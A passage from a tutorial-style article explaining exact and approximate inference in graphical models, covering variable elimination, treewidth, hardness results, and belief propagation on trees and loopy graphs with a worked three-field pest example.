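# Belief propagation and Gibbs sampling as local computation, and what they explain about neural networks that reason by iteration

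## Probability models with many variables, and why queries on them are hard

Belief propagation and Gibbs sampling are two algorithms for reasoning about many uncertain quantities that depend on one another, such as the pixels of a noisy photograph or the genes of a large family. Judea Pearl formalised belief propagation in 1982, and Stuart and Donald Geman introduced Gibbs sampling two years later in work on restoring images. Both algorithms break one enormous calculation into a long series of small ones, each involving a single variable and the variables directly linked to it. The answers are often approximate, which people accept because the full calculation is infeasible for many models of practical size.

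### A distribution made of small tables

A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values that a set of variables can take. It is too large to write out in full for more than a few dozen variables, so modellers build it from factors, which are tables of non-negative weights over a few variables each, with high weights for combinations that go well together. An assignment gives every variable a value, and its weight is the product of the matching entries in all the factors. Dividing by the sum of the weights of all assignments, called the partition function Z, turns weights into probabilities. The name comes from statistical physics, where a state with energy E at temperature T has weight e^(−E/T), in the notation of the University of Washington's lecture notes *Variational methods*. A modeller starts with the factors but not Z, and much of the difficulty of answering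 queries comes from that.

A model with three variables, x1, x2 and x3, each either plus or minus, is small enough to solve by hand. The variables could stand for three crop fields in which a pest is present (plus) or absent (minus), a smaller version of the running example in *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (Peyrard, Cros and colleagues, 2015). Linked fields tend to share their state, so each linked pair has a factor with weight 3 if the two variables agree and 1 if they differ. Evidence about the first field, say from a trap that is usually right, adds a factor on x1 alone, with weight 4 for plus and 1 for minus. The chain version has the links x1–x2 and x2–x3, and the triangle version adds x1–x3.

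| x1, x2, x3 | Weight in the chain | Weight in the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | 4·3·3 = 36 | 36·3 = 108 |
| + + − | 4·3·1 = 12 | 12·1 = 12 |
| + − + | 4·1·1 = 4 | 4·3 = 12 |
| + − − | 4·1·3 = 12 | 12·1 = 12 |
| − + + | 1·1·3 = 3 | 3·1 = 3 |
| − + − | 1·1·1 = 1 | 1·3 = 3 |
| − − + | 1·3·1 = 3 | 3·1 = 3 |
| − − − | 1·3·3 = 9 | 9·3 = 27 |
| Z | 80 | 180 |

The usual query is for a marginal, the probability distribution of one variable with all the others summed out. For x2 in the chain, the four rows with x2 = plus add up to 36 + 12 + 3 + 1 = 52, so the probability of plus is 52/80 = 0.65. The same method gives 0.80 for x1 and 0.575 for x3. The evidence moves x1 0.30 above an even chance, and each link halves that shift, to 0.15 for x2 and 0.075 for x3. In the triangle, the probabilities of plus are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.70. There the evidence affects x2 both directly and through x3, so x2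 is more likely to be plus than in the chain, though the increase is smaller than adding the two effects would suggest.

Observing a variable directly works like the trap, except that it gives weight zero to every value but the observed one. Suppose a farmer inspects the third field of the chain and finds no pest. Only the four rows with x3 = minus remain, their weights sum to 34, and the probability that the first field has the pest drops from 0.80 to 24/34, about 0.71. Most practical queries are conditional in this way, and conditioning greatly affects how hard they are.

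*Factor Graphs and the Sum-Product Algorithm* (Kschischang, Frey and Loeliger, 2001) introduced the name factor graph for a drawing that shows which variables appear in each factor. It has one node for every variable, one for every factor, and an edge between each factor and the variables that appear in it. The chain's factor graph has no loops, but the triangle's extra link creates one. Drawing only the variables, with an edge between any two that share a factor, loses information. Peyrard and colleagues point out that three pairwise factors on three variables then give the same graph as a single factor over all three.

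### Enumeration and elimination

Eight rows are easy to go through, but a hundred binary variables have 2^100 assignments, about 1.27 × 10^30. A machine that went through a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. Yet only 398 numbers define a chain of a hundred such variables with evidence at one end, because it has 99 link factors of four entries each and one evidence factor of two.

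For a chain there is a much better way, which rests on nothing deeper than the school rule ab + ac = a(b + c). Suppose the query is about x3. The link factor between x2 and x3 does not involve x1, so one can pull it outside the sum over x1 and do that sum first, once for each value of x2:

x2 = plus: 4·3 + 1·1 = 13
x2 = minus: 4·1 + 1·3 = 7

These two numbers replace x1, its evidence and its link. The table (13, 7) now contains everything the model implied about x2 from that side, and belief propagation sends tables like this along the edges as messages. Summing out x2 in the same way gives 13·3 + 7·1 = 46 for x3 = plus and 13·1 + 7·3 = 34 for x3 = minus. The total is again Z = 80, and 46/80 = 0.575, as before.

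This procedure is called variable elimination. In general, it picks a variable, multiplies all the factors that contain it, sums over its values, and replaces those factors with the resulting table, which is a new factor over the variable's neighbours. It then repeats with another variable. On the chain of a hundred variables, it needs 99 eliminations with four multiplications and two additions each, or about 600 operations instead of a sum over 10^30 rows, and the answer is exact. Replacing the sums with maxima gives the weight of the most likely assignment (36 in the chain of three) with the same number of operations, but turning that weight into a probability still requires Z.

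Eliminating x1 from the triangle merges the evidence with two link factors and produces a joint table over x2 and x3, with entries 37, 15, 15 and 13. Queries become hard when these intermediate tables grow large. A table's size depends on how many neighbours the variable has when it is eliminated, and it doubles with every extra binary neighbour. The order of elimination therefore matters. If one central binary variable is linked to 99 others, eliminating the outer variables first never produces a table with more than two entries, but eliminating the centre first produces a table over all 99 others, with 2^99 entries.

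### Treewidth

The treewidth of a graph measures this cost. The width of an elimination order is the largest number of neighbours any variable has when it is eliminated, and the treewidth is the smallest width over all possible orders. Peyrard and colleagues show that if every variable has at most K values, eliminating a variable with w neighbours takes time proportional to K^(w+1) and memory proportional to K^w. With the best order, the total time is linear in the number of variables and exponential in the treewidth, so elimination may be easy on a model with a million variables and infeasible on one with two hundred.

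Every tree, including a chain, has treewidth 1, and a triangle has treewidth 2. A rectangular grid with r rows and c columns has treewidth min(r, c). On a 10 × 10 grid of binary variables, each elimination goes through at most 2^11 = 2,048 combinations, so eliminating all 100 variables takes about 200,000 combinations in total, even though the model has 2^100 assignments. A grid for a black-and-white image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels would need a table with 2^1000 entries.

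Finding the treewidth of an arbitrary graph is itself NP-hard, so in practice programs use greedy rules, such as always eliminating the variable with the fewest neighbours left. A poor order slows the computation, but the answers are still exact. Peyrard and colleagues tried this on 1,344 benchmark problems from fields such as computer vision and genetics, with averages of roughly 200 to 900 variables. The task was to find the most likely assignment. With a 4-gigabyte limit, plain variable elimination ran out of memory on 83% of the problems. Exact methods that combine elimination with search did better.

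Having only a few links per variable does not help much. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) starts from a theorem that once the number of links in a random graph exceeds a certain constant multiple of the number of variables, the treewidth almost surely grows in proportion to the number of variables. Elimination on such a graph takes time exponential in the number of variables, as enumeration does, though with a smaller exponent.

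### Worst-case hardness

Other algorithms probably can't avoid this exponential growth in every case. In 1990 Gregory Cooper showed that exact inference is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, which are models whose factors are the conditional probabilities of each variable given its "parents", so Z is 1. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and almost no complexity theorist expects a fast algorithm for one. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, traces the result to these networks' ability to encode logical formulas.

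A formula made of clauses, each of which constrains three true-or-false variables, can be encoded by giving every clause a factor with weight 1 if the three values satisfy it and 0 otherwise. An assignment that satisfies the whole formula then has weight 1 and any other has weight 0, so Z is the number of satisfying assignments. Anyone who could always compute Z quickly could also quickly decide whether a formula has a solution, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

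Computing Z solves a harder problem than deciding whether a solution exists, because it also counts the solutions. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (journal version 1996), proved that counting satisfying assignments is intractable even for Horn formulas, a restricted type for which a computer can find a solution in linear time. Roth also found that approximating the count is intractable for most of the restricted types in the paper.

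Most users want only approximate marginals, but computing these with guaranteed accuracy is also hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved the central result in 1993. As Kwisthout (2016) states it in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 1/2 unless P = NP, even with a single observed variable and at most three parents per variable. A program that ignores its input and always prints 0.5 is already within 1/2 of the truth, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed improvement on that error bound unless P = NP.

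A fast algorithm that estimated every conditional probability to within 0.49 could be used to solve satisfiability quickly. Suppose a formula has a solution. We condition on the formula being true and estimate the probability that its first variable is true. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the real probability is above zero, so some solution has that variable true, and we fix it as true. If the estimate is lower, the real probability is below 1, so some solution has the variable false, and we fix it as false. Repeating this for the remaining variables, given the values already fixed, produces a solution. If we run the same procedure on a formula with no solution, the final assignment fails to satisfy it, which we can check quickly. According to Huggins, even a randomised algorithm that succeeded with high probability would imply that NP lies within RP, the class of problems that a computer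 can solve quickly with random choices and one-sided error, and complexity theorists do not believe that.

Some queries fall outside the theorem's conditions, though, and are easier to approximate. Without any evidence, one can sample a Bayesian network by drawing each variable given its parents, from the top down, and then counting. The number of samples needed depends only on the error one will tolerate. With evidence, one can discard the samples that contradict it, but if the evidence had a prior probability of one in a million, only about one sample in a million is kept. In 1997 Dagum and Luby found a fast randomised algorithm that handles evidence in networks whose conditional probabilities are not extreme. Huggins concludes that near-determinism is what makes approximation hard, since probabilities close to 0 and 1 make it possible to embed a logical formula in the network. Kwisthout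 adds that the number of observed variables also has to stay small, a restriction Huggins leaves out.

Low treewidth is nearly the only structural property of a graph that makes exact inference tractable. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) proved that no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time, unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails. That hypothesis holds that satisfiability with three-variable clauses takes exponential time. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion for undirected models of binary variables. Both results are about arbitrary tables, and inference with a particular set of tables can still be easy on a graph of high treewidth. All of these theorems concern the worst case, and they don't establish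 how often hard instances occur or at what sharp thresholds they appear.

### What makes a computation local

Variable elimination takes small steps on a chain, but in a graph with many loops it keeps creating tables over variables that never shared a factor in the original model. Belief propagation and Gibbs sampling never do this. Their steps are local, meaning that each step reads the current state of one variable and its neighbours (the variables it shares a factor with), together with the factors that join them, and writes its result back to the same neighbourhood. *Belief Propagation Converges to Gaussian Distributions in Sparsely-Connected Factor Graphs* (Yates, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes belief propagation as message passing in which nodes interact only with their neighbours.

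Computation can be local in this way because, in these models, a variable is independent of everything else once the values of all its neighbours are fixed. In the chain, if x2 is plus then x3 is plus with probability 3/4, and the trap in the first field no longer affects that probability. The computation needed for a step therefore depends on the size of the neighbourhood, not on the total number of variables. Information from distant variables has to arrive through the neighbours, over many steps.

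The hardness results also apply to methods that work by small local steps, because a polynomial number of such steps still takes only polynomial time. By Dagum and Luby's theorem, any local method that always runs in polynomial time must sometimes be badly wrong, unless P = NP (or the randomised equivalent). When such a method does well, something about the particular model must make it easy, such as the shape of its graph or weights that are not extreme.

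Many neural networks now also work by repetition. Some apply the same layers repeatedly to a hidden state, others fill in missing words in a text and revise them, and language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Komisarczyk, Mathur and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Inference Machines for Neural Reasoning* that such procedures can be understood like belief propagation and Gibbs sampling, as ways of splitting a long reasoning task into small blocks of inference. If an iterating network works this way, one should be able to identify its variables, their neighbourhoods, and a distribution that its repeated steps approximate. If these cannot be identified, the network may have only repetition in common with those algorithms.

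## Belief propagation on graphs without loops

Variable elimination answers one query at a time, so finding the marginal of every variable in a chain of 100 takes 100 runs. Most of the work in these runs is repeated. For example, the runs for the last two variables both begin by summing out the first 98. Belief propagation stores these partial sums and reuses them, so two sweeps through the graph give every marginal.

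### From elimination to messages

Call the trap's factor in the three-variable chain T, the link between x1 and x2 A, and the link between x2 and x3 B. The weight of each value of x2 is the sum of T·A·B over all values of x1 and x3. T and A don't involve x3, and B doesn't involve x1, so the sum splits into a product of two smaller sums:

weight of x2 = (sum over x1 of T·A) × (sum over x3 of B)

The first sum is the table (13, 7) from the elimination above, with the entry for plus written first. The second is (4, 4), because 3 + 1 = 4 whichever value x2 has. Multiplying them entry by entry gives 52 and 28, and 52/80 = 0.65. Each sum is a table over x2 alone that covers everything on one side of x2, and these tables are the messages. In a larger tree, x2 might have five factors attached to it. There would then be five sums, and each would split again in the same way further out.

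This recursion uses two kinds of message, m(x→f) from variable x to factor f and m(f→x) from f to x. Products in the formulas are entrywise.

Variable to factor: m(x→f) = the product of m(g→x) over all factors g attached to x, except f itself.

Factor to variable: m(f→x) = the sum, over all values of f's other variables y, of f times the product of their messages m(y→f).

Belief: b(x) = the product of m(f→x) over all factors attached to x, divided by its total.

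The two message formulas are the sum-product updates, and the belief is the algorithm's estimate of the marginal. Both updates leave out the message that came from the receiver, a restriction called the exclusion rule. A variable with only one factor has no other messages to multiply, so it sends (1, 1). On the chain, sweeping right and then back produces the following messages.

| Message | Plus | Minus |
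|---|---|---|
| T → x1 | 4 | 1 |
| x1 → A | 4 | 1 |
| A → x2 | 4·3 + 1·1 = 13 | 4·1 + 1·3 = 7 |
| x2 → B | 13 | 7 |
| B → x3 | 13·3 + 7·1 = 46 | 13·1 + 7·3 = 34 |
| x3 → B | 1 | 1 |
| B → x2 | 1·3 + 1·1 = 4 | 1·1 + 1·3 = 4 |
| x2 → A | 4 | 4 |
| A → x1 | 4·3 + 4·1 = 16 | 4·1 + 4·3 = 16 |

The products of incoming messages are (4·16, 1·16) = (64, 16) at x1, (52, 28) at x2 and (46, 34) at x3. Each pair sums to Z = 80. Dividing the first entries by Z gives beliefs of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.575, which match the marginals from the full table.

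The messages from the right are flat here because there is no evidence on that side. If the farmer inspects the third field and finds no pest, x3 sends (0, 1) instead of (1, 1). The message from B to x2 becomes (1, 3), and the one from A to x1 becomes (6, 10). The products at x1 are now 24 and 10, so the probability of the pest in that field is 24/34, or 0.71, as before. Only the four messages that point away from x3 change.

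### Why the answer is exact on a tree

If a factor graph has no loops, cutting the edge between a variable x and one of its factors, f, splits the graph into two pieces with no variables in common. The message m(f→x) is then, for each value of x, the product of all the factors in f's piece, summed over all the variables in that piece.

The proof works inwards from the ends of the tree. A factor with no other variable, such as the trap, forms a piece by itself, so the claim holds there. For any other factor f, assume the claim holds for all pieces further out. Each of f's other variables, y, has further pieces attached to it, and these share no variable except y. For each value of y, multiplying their totals therefore gives the total of their product, just as (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd. Multiplying these results by f and summing over the other variables gives the total weight of f's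 piece. The pieces around x together contain every factor exactly once, so the product of all messages to x is the unnormalised marginal of x.

The pieces are independent of each other once x is fixed, so multiplying is the correct way to combine their evidence. The algorithm multiplies in the same way on any graph, but the independence assumption fails when there are loops, as Yang, Wang and Lan (2026) note in *Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs*.

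Whether belief propagation is guaranteed to be exact depends on whether the factor graph has loops, and merging factors can sometimes remove them. If a single factor with eight entries replaces the triangle's three links, the factor graph becomes a tree, and the algorithm gives exactly 0.70 for x2. The merged factor needs a larger table, so merging moves the treewidth problem into the factors without solving it.

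### Cost and number of rounds

Computing a message out of a factor over d variables with K values each requires a sum over K^d entries, and a full run needs one message in each direction along every edge. In the chain of 100 binary variables, the 99 links have 198 outgoing messages, each of which takes four multiplications and two additions. The beliefs take about 200 more multiplications, so computing all 100 marginals takes about 1,400 operations. Running elimination separately for each variable would take about 60,000, and enumeration would go through 2^100 assignments.

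Programs usually rescale each message so that its entries add up to 1, which doesn't affect the beliefs. Without rescaling, the numbers become too large for standard floating point, which goes up to about 10^308. For a chain of 1,000 variables with these weights, Z is about 10^602.

Messages can also be updated in parallel instead of in two sweeps. Every variable starts with flat messages, and in each round all variables recompute their outgoing messages at once, using the messages from the previous round. The lecture notes *Sum-Product Algorithms* show that a message stops changing once the number of rounds exceeds the height of the subtree behind it. All messages are therefore final after a number of rounds equal to the tree's diameter, which is the number of links in its longest path.

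The chain of 100 variables needs 99 rounds, and most of the messages sent in those rounds are repeats. A balanced binary tree of 127 variables needs only 12 rounds, so parallel hardware helps much more there. Messages can also be updated in any order, and on a tree the result is the same as long as every message keeps getting updated. Pearl's 1982 paper, *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*, points out that a clock, the arrival of new data or chance could trigger the updates.

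### Log-odds

For a binary variable, only the ratio between the two entries of a message matters, so a single number can replace the table, usually the log-odds L = ln(m(plus)/m(minus)). Messages are then combined by adding their log-odds instead of multiplying their entries. If the third field also has a trap that shows the pest, with weights 4 and 1, x2 receives a message of 13 to 7 from each side. Each message has log-odds of 0.62, the sum is 1.24, and the probability that x2 is plus is 0.775.

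Passing a message through a link is less simple. For a link with weight w for agreement and 1 for disagreement, define c = (w − 1)/(w + 1), which is 1/2 when w = 3. The outgoing log-odds are

L(out) = 2·artanh(c·tanh(L(in)/2))

In the formula, tanh(L/2) equals P(plus) − P(minus). Each link multiplies this difference by c. The trap gives x1 a difference of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which becomes 0.3 at x2 and 0.15 at x3. This is why each link halved the shift in the earlier example. A link also limits how much evidence can pass through it. Even if x1 were certainly plus, x2 would receive log-odds of only ln 3, or odds of 3 to 1.

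In this form, the exclusion rule is a subtraction. Before replying to a neighbour, a variable adds up all its evidence and subtracts what that neighbour sent. Bouttier, Jardri and Denève (2024) write the algorithm this way in *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, and observe that the link formula resembles the S-shaped function that a unit in a neural network applies to its input.

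### What goes wrong without the exclusion rule

*A normative approach to radicalization in social networks* (Bouttier, Leclercq et al., 2023) illustrates the rule with two people, Robert and Anna, who share their beliefs with each other. If Robert tells Anna everything he believes, that includes what she told him earlier, and she will count it again as new evidence. He should tell her only what he learned from other sources.

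The same thing happens on the chain if each variable sends its whole belief through the link instead of leaving out the message it got from the receiver. The table gives the probability of plus for x1, x2 and x3 after each parallel round.

| Round | With the exclusion rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80, 0.65, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.65, 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.65, 0.575 | 0.844, 0.65, 0.575 |
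| 3 | no change | 0.844, 0.704, 0.575 |
| 4 | no change | 0.858, 0.704, 0.602 |
| Limit | 0.80, 0.65, 0.575 | 0.865, 0.730, 0.615 |

The error starts in round 2, when x2 has a belief of 0.65 that comes entirely from the trap in the first field. This belief returns to x1 through the link as odds of 23 to 17. These multiply the trap's odds of 4 to 1, so the same evidence is counted twice and the belief at x1 rises to 0.844. The two beliefs then keep raising each other until they settle on the wrong values, even though the graph has no loops.

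The error is much larger with stronger links. Suppose agreement has weight 9 instead of 3, and the trap provides almost no evidence, with odds of 1.01 to 1. The correct marginals are all between 0.50 and 0.503. Without the exclusion rule, the beliefs climb to about 0.83, 0.91 and 0.83 because the three variables repeatedly reinforce each other.

Pearl's paper described this danger as the main obstacle to reasoning by local messages. A stronger belief in a hypothesis makes its expected evidence more likely, which in turn strengthens the belief, and Pearl asked how two communicating processors could avoid "an infinite updating loop". He solved this by using division to apply the exclusion rule. A parent variable posts its full belief for all its children, and each child divides out its own last message before using it. On the chain, dividing x2's products (52, 28) by x3's contribution (4, 4)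 leaves (13, 7), the message x3 should receive.

Some researchers think that brains make a similar mistake. *Perceptual multistability* (2025) describes a proposal, called circular inference, that the brain's version of belief propagation sometimes removes too little of the returning information. This could explain hallucinations and beliefs that withstand contrary evidence.

### The most likely assignment

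As in elimination, replacing the sums with maxima gives a valid algorithm, called max-product, because the proof of exactness uses only the distributive law, and max(ab, ac) = a·max(b, c) for non-negative weights. Before normalisation, the belief for each value of a variable is the weight of the best assignment that includes that value. On the chain, the beliefs are (36, 9) for x1, (36, 12) for x2 and (36, 12) for x3. Plus has the larger belief for every variable, so the most likely assignment is plus for all three fields, with probability 36/80 = 0.45.

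When beliefs tie, choosing each variable's value separately can give the wrong assignment. Without the trap, all-plus and all-minus both have weight 9, so every variable's belief is tied between plus and minus. Separate choices could then produce plus, minus, plus, which has weight 1. A program avoids this by recording which values gave each maximum and tracing them back from one variable, so that all the choices belong to the same assignment.

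### Gallager, Pearl and the common form

Robert Gallager used these messages two decades before Pearl, to correct errors in transmitted data. His *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (1962) studied codes in which every bit takes part in a few parity checks, each of which requires a small group of bits to contain an even number of ones. Following the exclusion rule, the decoder calculates a separate probability that a bit is 1 for each check on that bit, "each one omitting 1 parity-check set" and using the received signal and all the bit's other checks.

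A check on k bits is a factor with 2^k entries, but Gallager found a formula that avoids summing over them. If independent bits equal 1 with probabilities P1, P2 and so on, the probability that an even number of them equal 1 is [1 + (1 − 2P1)(1 − 2P2)…]/2. Each term in parentheses is the probability that a bit is 0 minus the probability that it is 1, so these differences multiply here as they do along the links of the chain. The work per bit in each iteration doesn't depend on the length of the message. Gallager knew that the calculation was exact only until the tree of checks around a bit "closes upon itself", and he expected the resulting errors to be minor.

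Pearl developed the algorithm for expert systems, programs that reasoned from uncertain rules in fields such as medicine. He showed that exact Bayesian updating on a tree needs only local steps, although many designers of expert systems believed that a workable system had to depart from the laws of probability. A variable with n values and m children stores n² + mn + 2n numbers, which is 12 for a binary variable with two children. The 1982 scheme allowed each variable only one parent. Kim and Pearl's *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* extended it to variables with several parents, and Pearl's 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, made the method widely known. In the 1990s coding theorists, among them David MacKay and Radford Neal, recognised Gallager's decoder as an instance of Pearl's algorithm.

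Kschischang, Frey and Loeliger's 2001 paper on factor graphs put these methods and older algorithms for sequences into a common form. One of the sequence algorithms is the forward-backward algorithm for hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes step by step and each step yields a noisy observation. A chain of fields with a trap in each is such a model. The forward pass sends messages to the right, and the backward pass sends them to the left. Their product at each step, combined with that step's observation, gives the probability of the hidden state. Replacing the sums with maxima turns the forward pass into the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of states.

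For continuous variables, such as a robot's position over time, integrals replace the sums. If each link depends only on the difference between its two variables, sending a message through it amounts to adding independent noise. Yates and colleagues use this to prove that, under mild conditions on the noise, messages along a long chain approach a Gaussian distribution, whatever the shape of the evidence at the start of the chain. A mean and a variance are then nearly enough to describe each message.

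## Belief propagation on graphs with loops

The sum-product updates don't refer to the shape of the graph, so a program can run them on a graph with loops as easily as on a tree. However, the proof of exactness no longer applies, and the messages may never stop changing. People still run the algorithm this way, repeating rounds until the messages settle, and call it loopy belief propagation. Pearl warned in his 1988 book that messages could circulate around the loops indefinitely, and that any equilibrium they reached would not give the true probabilities. *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022) notes that he still recommended the method as an approximation.

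### Evidence that returns to its source

The triangle of fields is the smallest case. Its true marginals are 0.80 for x1, which has the trap, and 0.70 for x2 and x3. Parallel rounds from flat messages give these beliefs:

| Round | x1 | x2 and x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.715 |
| 3 | 0.844 | 0.715 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.726 |
| 5 | 0.844 | 0.730 |
| 6 | 0.847 | 0.730 |
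| Fixed point | 0.847 | 0.731 |
| True marginal | 0.800 | 0.700 |

The beliefs stop at a fixed point, a state that the updates leave unchanged, where they are too confident about all three fields. The belief at x1 jumps in round 3 because the trap's own evidence has returned to it. The evidence went from x1 to x2, on to x3 and back to x1, which the exclusion rule allows because it only bars a message from returning over the link it has just crossed. The trap's difference of 0.6 between plus and minus halves at each of the three links, so x1 receives a difference of 0.075 from each direction, and the update counts both as new evidence. The links alone favour neither value, so the correct belief at x1 is what the trap implies. In this example the beliefs after two rounds are better than the final ones.

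For a single loop, one can calculate the error exactly. A message that arrives at x1 with entries (p, q) is multiplied by the trap's weights, passes through three links and returns as (144p + 28q, 112p + 36q). Each trip round the triangle therefore multiplies the message by the same 2 × 2 matrix. Repeated trips drive the message towards the matrix's leading eigenvector, which the matrix only rescales. Its entries are in the ratio 1.177 to 1. Two such messages and the trap's weights give x1 odds of 4 × 1.177², or 5.54 to 1, which is the probability of 0.847 in the table.

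The table's two eigenvalues are 167.8 and 12.2, and they add up to Z = 180. Each trip around the loop multiplies the remaining distance to the fixed point by their ratio, 0.073. If the belief is b, the true marginal is (167.8·b + 12.2·(1 − b))/180, so a belief of 0.847 corresponds to a true marginal of 0.80, and a belief of 0.731 to 0.70. When the second eigenvalue is much smaller than the first, the messages settle quickly and the beliefs are close to the true marginals.

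*Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 1999) lists this link between speed and accuracy among the known results for graphs with one loop. On such graphs the messages always converge unless the tables are deterministic. If the variables are binary, rounding the beliefs of those on the loop gives their most probable values, even where the beliefs are wrong. In the triangle, rounding gives plus for all three fields, the assignment with weight 108 out of 180. Graphs with several loops have no comparable guarantee.

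### The computation tree

The belief that loopy belief propagation computes for a variable after n rounds is the variable's exact marginal in a different model, called the computation tree. Ihler, Fisher and Willsky (2005), in *Loopy Belief Propagation*, credit Tatikonda and Jordan with this result. The root of the tree is the variable itself, and its children are copies of all its neighbours. Below each copy are copies of all its neighbours except its parent, and the tree continues this way for n levels.

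The triangle's computation tree is a chain that grows at both ends with every round. The variables x1, x2 and x3 repeat in order along the chain, and every third variable has its own copy of the trap. The belief of 0.847 is correct for an endless row of fields whose traps all gave the same reading. The real model has only one trap, and belief propagation counts its reading repeatedly.

The error is smaller in longer loops. In a loop of ten fields with the same links and a single trap, the nearest copy of the trap is ten links from the root. Its difference of 0.6 halves at each link, so the belief at x1 is 0.8004 instead of 0.80. Stronger links preserve more of the difference. If agreement has weight 9, each link preserves 0.8 of it, and about a tenth remains after ten links.

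With more than one loop, the tree branches. If five fields are all linked to one another, each copy below the root has three children, and the tenth level of the tree contains 78,732 copies of the five variables. The evidence returning along all these routes can add up to a large amount, even when little returns along each one.

### The Bethe free energy

The computation tree describes belief propagation after a given number of rounds, while a formula from statistical physics describes its fixed points. The formula starts from the free energy of a trial distribution q over complete assignments, which is the sum of q·ln(q/weight) over all assignments. The minimum over q is exactly −ln Z, attained when q is the true distribution. For the triangle, the minimum is −ln 180. A trial distribution has as many entries as the model has assignments, so finding the minimum this way is no easier than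 enumeration.

The Bethe free energy replaces q with small tables: a belief b(a) over the variables of each factor a, and a belief b(i) for each variable i. In the form that Heskes uses in *Stable Fixed Points of Loopy Belief Propagation Are Minima*, it is

F = Σ over factors a of Σ b(a)·ln(b(a)/f(a)) − Σ over variables i of (n(i) − 1)·Σ b(i)·ln b(i)

Here f(a) is the factor's table of weights, n(i) is the number of factors attached to variable i, and each inner sum runs over the entries of one table. Every belief table must add up to 1, and summing a factor's belief over all but one of its variables must give the belief of the remaining variable.

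The formula treats the average of the log-weights exactly but approximates the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. It adds the entropies of the factor tables, which counts each variable i a total of n(i) times, so it subtracts n(i) − 1 copies of that variable's entropy. This ignores any dependence that no single factor covers. On a tree there is no such dependence, and the chain's distribution is exactly P(x1, x2)·P(x2, x3)/P(x2). On the triangle, the formula misses the joint dependence among all three variables, and its value at the fixed point, −ln 167.8, includes the larger of the two eigenvalues but not the smaller.

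Jonathan Yedidia, William Freeman and Yair Weiss proved that the fixed points of belief propagation correspond one-to-one to the stationary points of the Bethe free energy, where it has no slope in any permitted direction. The proof gives each consistency condition a Lagrange multiplier, a variable that enforces it. Setting the slopes to zero then makes each factor's belief equal to the factor times one term for each of its variables. These terms are exponentials of the multipliers, and they have to satisfy the sum-product updates, so they are the messages of belief propagation.

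A stationary point can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. Heskes proved that a stable fixed point, where small disturbances die out, is a local minimum of the Bethe free energy. But a local minimum need not be a stable fixed point. Heskes's counterexample has four binary variables, each linked to the other three, with five positive link weights and one negative. Ordinary updates followed an erratic cycle, and updates with a step of one tenth followed a smoother one. A slower algorithm that minimises the Bethe free energy directly found a minimum, but belief propagation started there moved away from it.

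### When the messages must converge

Loopy belief propagation can fail in three ways. The messages may never converge, they may converge to different fixed points depending on where they start, or they may converge to a unique fixed point that gives the wrong beliefs. A short argument rules out the first two failures on the triangle, so only the third occurs there.

Belief propagation converges to a unique fixed point from any starting messages if (k − 1)·|c| is below 1 for every variable. Here k is the variable's number of neighbours, and |c| is the maximum slope of the link formula for log-odds, with c equal to 1/2 for the usual weights. Mooij and Kappen prove this in *Sufficient conditions for convergence of the Sum-Product Algorithm* by comparing two runs with different starting messages. Each link reduces any disagreement between the runs to at most |c| times its size, and a variable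 adds up k − 1 messages before it sends one. The largest disagreement therefore changes by a factor of at most (k − 1)·|c| per round, so the update is a contraction under the condition above. Ihler and colleagues reached a similar condition by studying how errors in messages spread. For a link whose largest entry is r times its smallest, they use (r − 1)/(r + 1) in place of |c|.

In the triangle, each outgoing message depends on one incoming message, so both versions give (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Any disagreement at least halves each round, so after ten rounds it is less than a thousandth of its original size. It actually shrinks somewhat faster, to about 0.42 of its size each round, because the trap makes x1 less sensitive to its messages. Mooij and Kappen derive a tighter bound that takes such evidence into account.

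The simple condition is often too cautious. A hub linked to 99 outer variables with these weights scores 98 × 0.5 = 49, yet the messages are final after two rounds because the graph is a tree. Mooij and Kappen's sharper test covers several rounds together. It builds a matrix that records which message feeds into which and how strongly, and guarantees convergence if the matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. For a tree the radius is 0. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and *Message Error Analysis of Loopy Belief Propagation for the Sum-Product Algorithm* (2010) describes the necessary ones as still unknown. The conditions also don't guarantee that the answer the messages converge to is accurate.

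### Several fixed points, or none that the updates can reach

Five fields, all linked to one another with the usual weights and with no traps, have a score of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Swapping plus and minus leaves every weight unchanged, so each true marginal is exactly 0.5. Flat messages give this answer, but they are an unstable fixed point. If all the messages lean slightly towards plus, the lean grows by about half each round at first, and every belief ends at 0.979. If they lean towards minus, every belief ends at 0.021. A trap at one field with odds of 1.01 to 1 is enough to start this growth.

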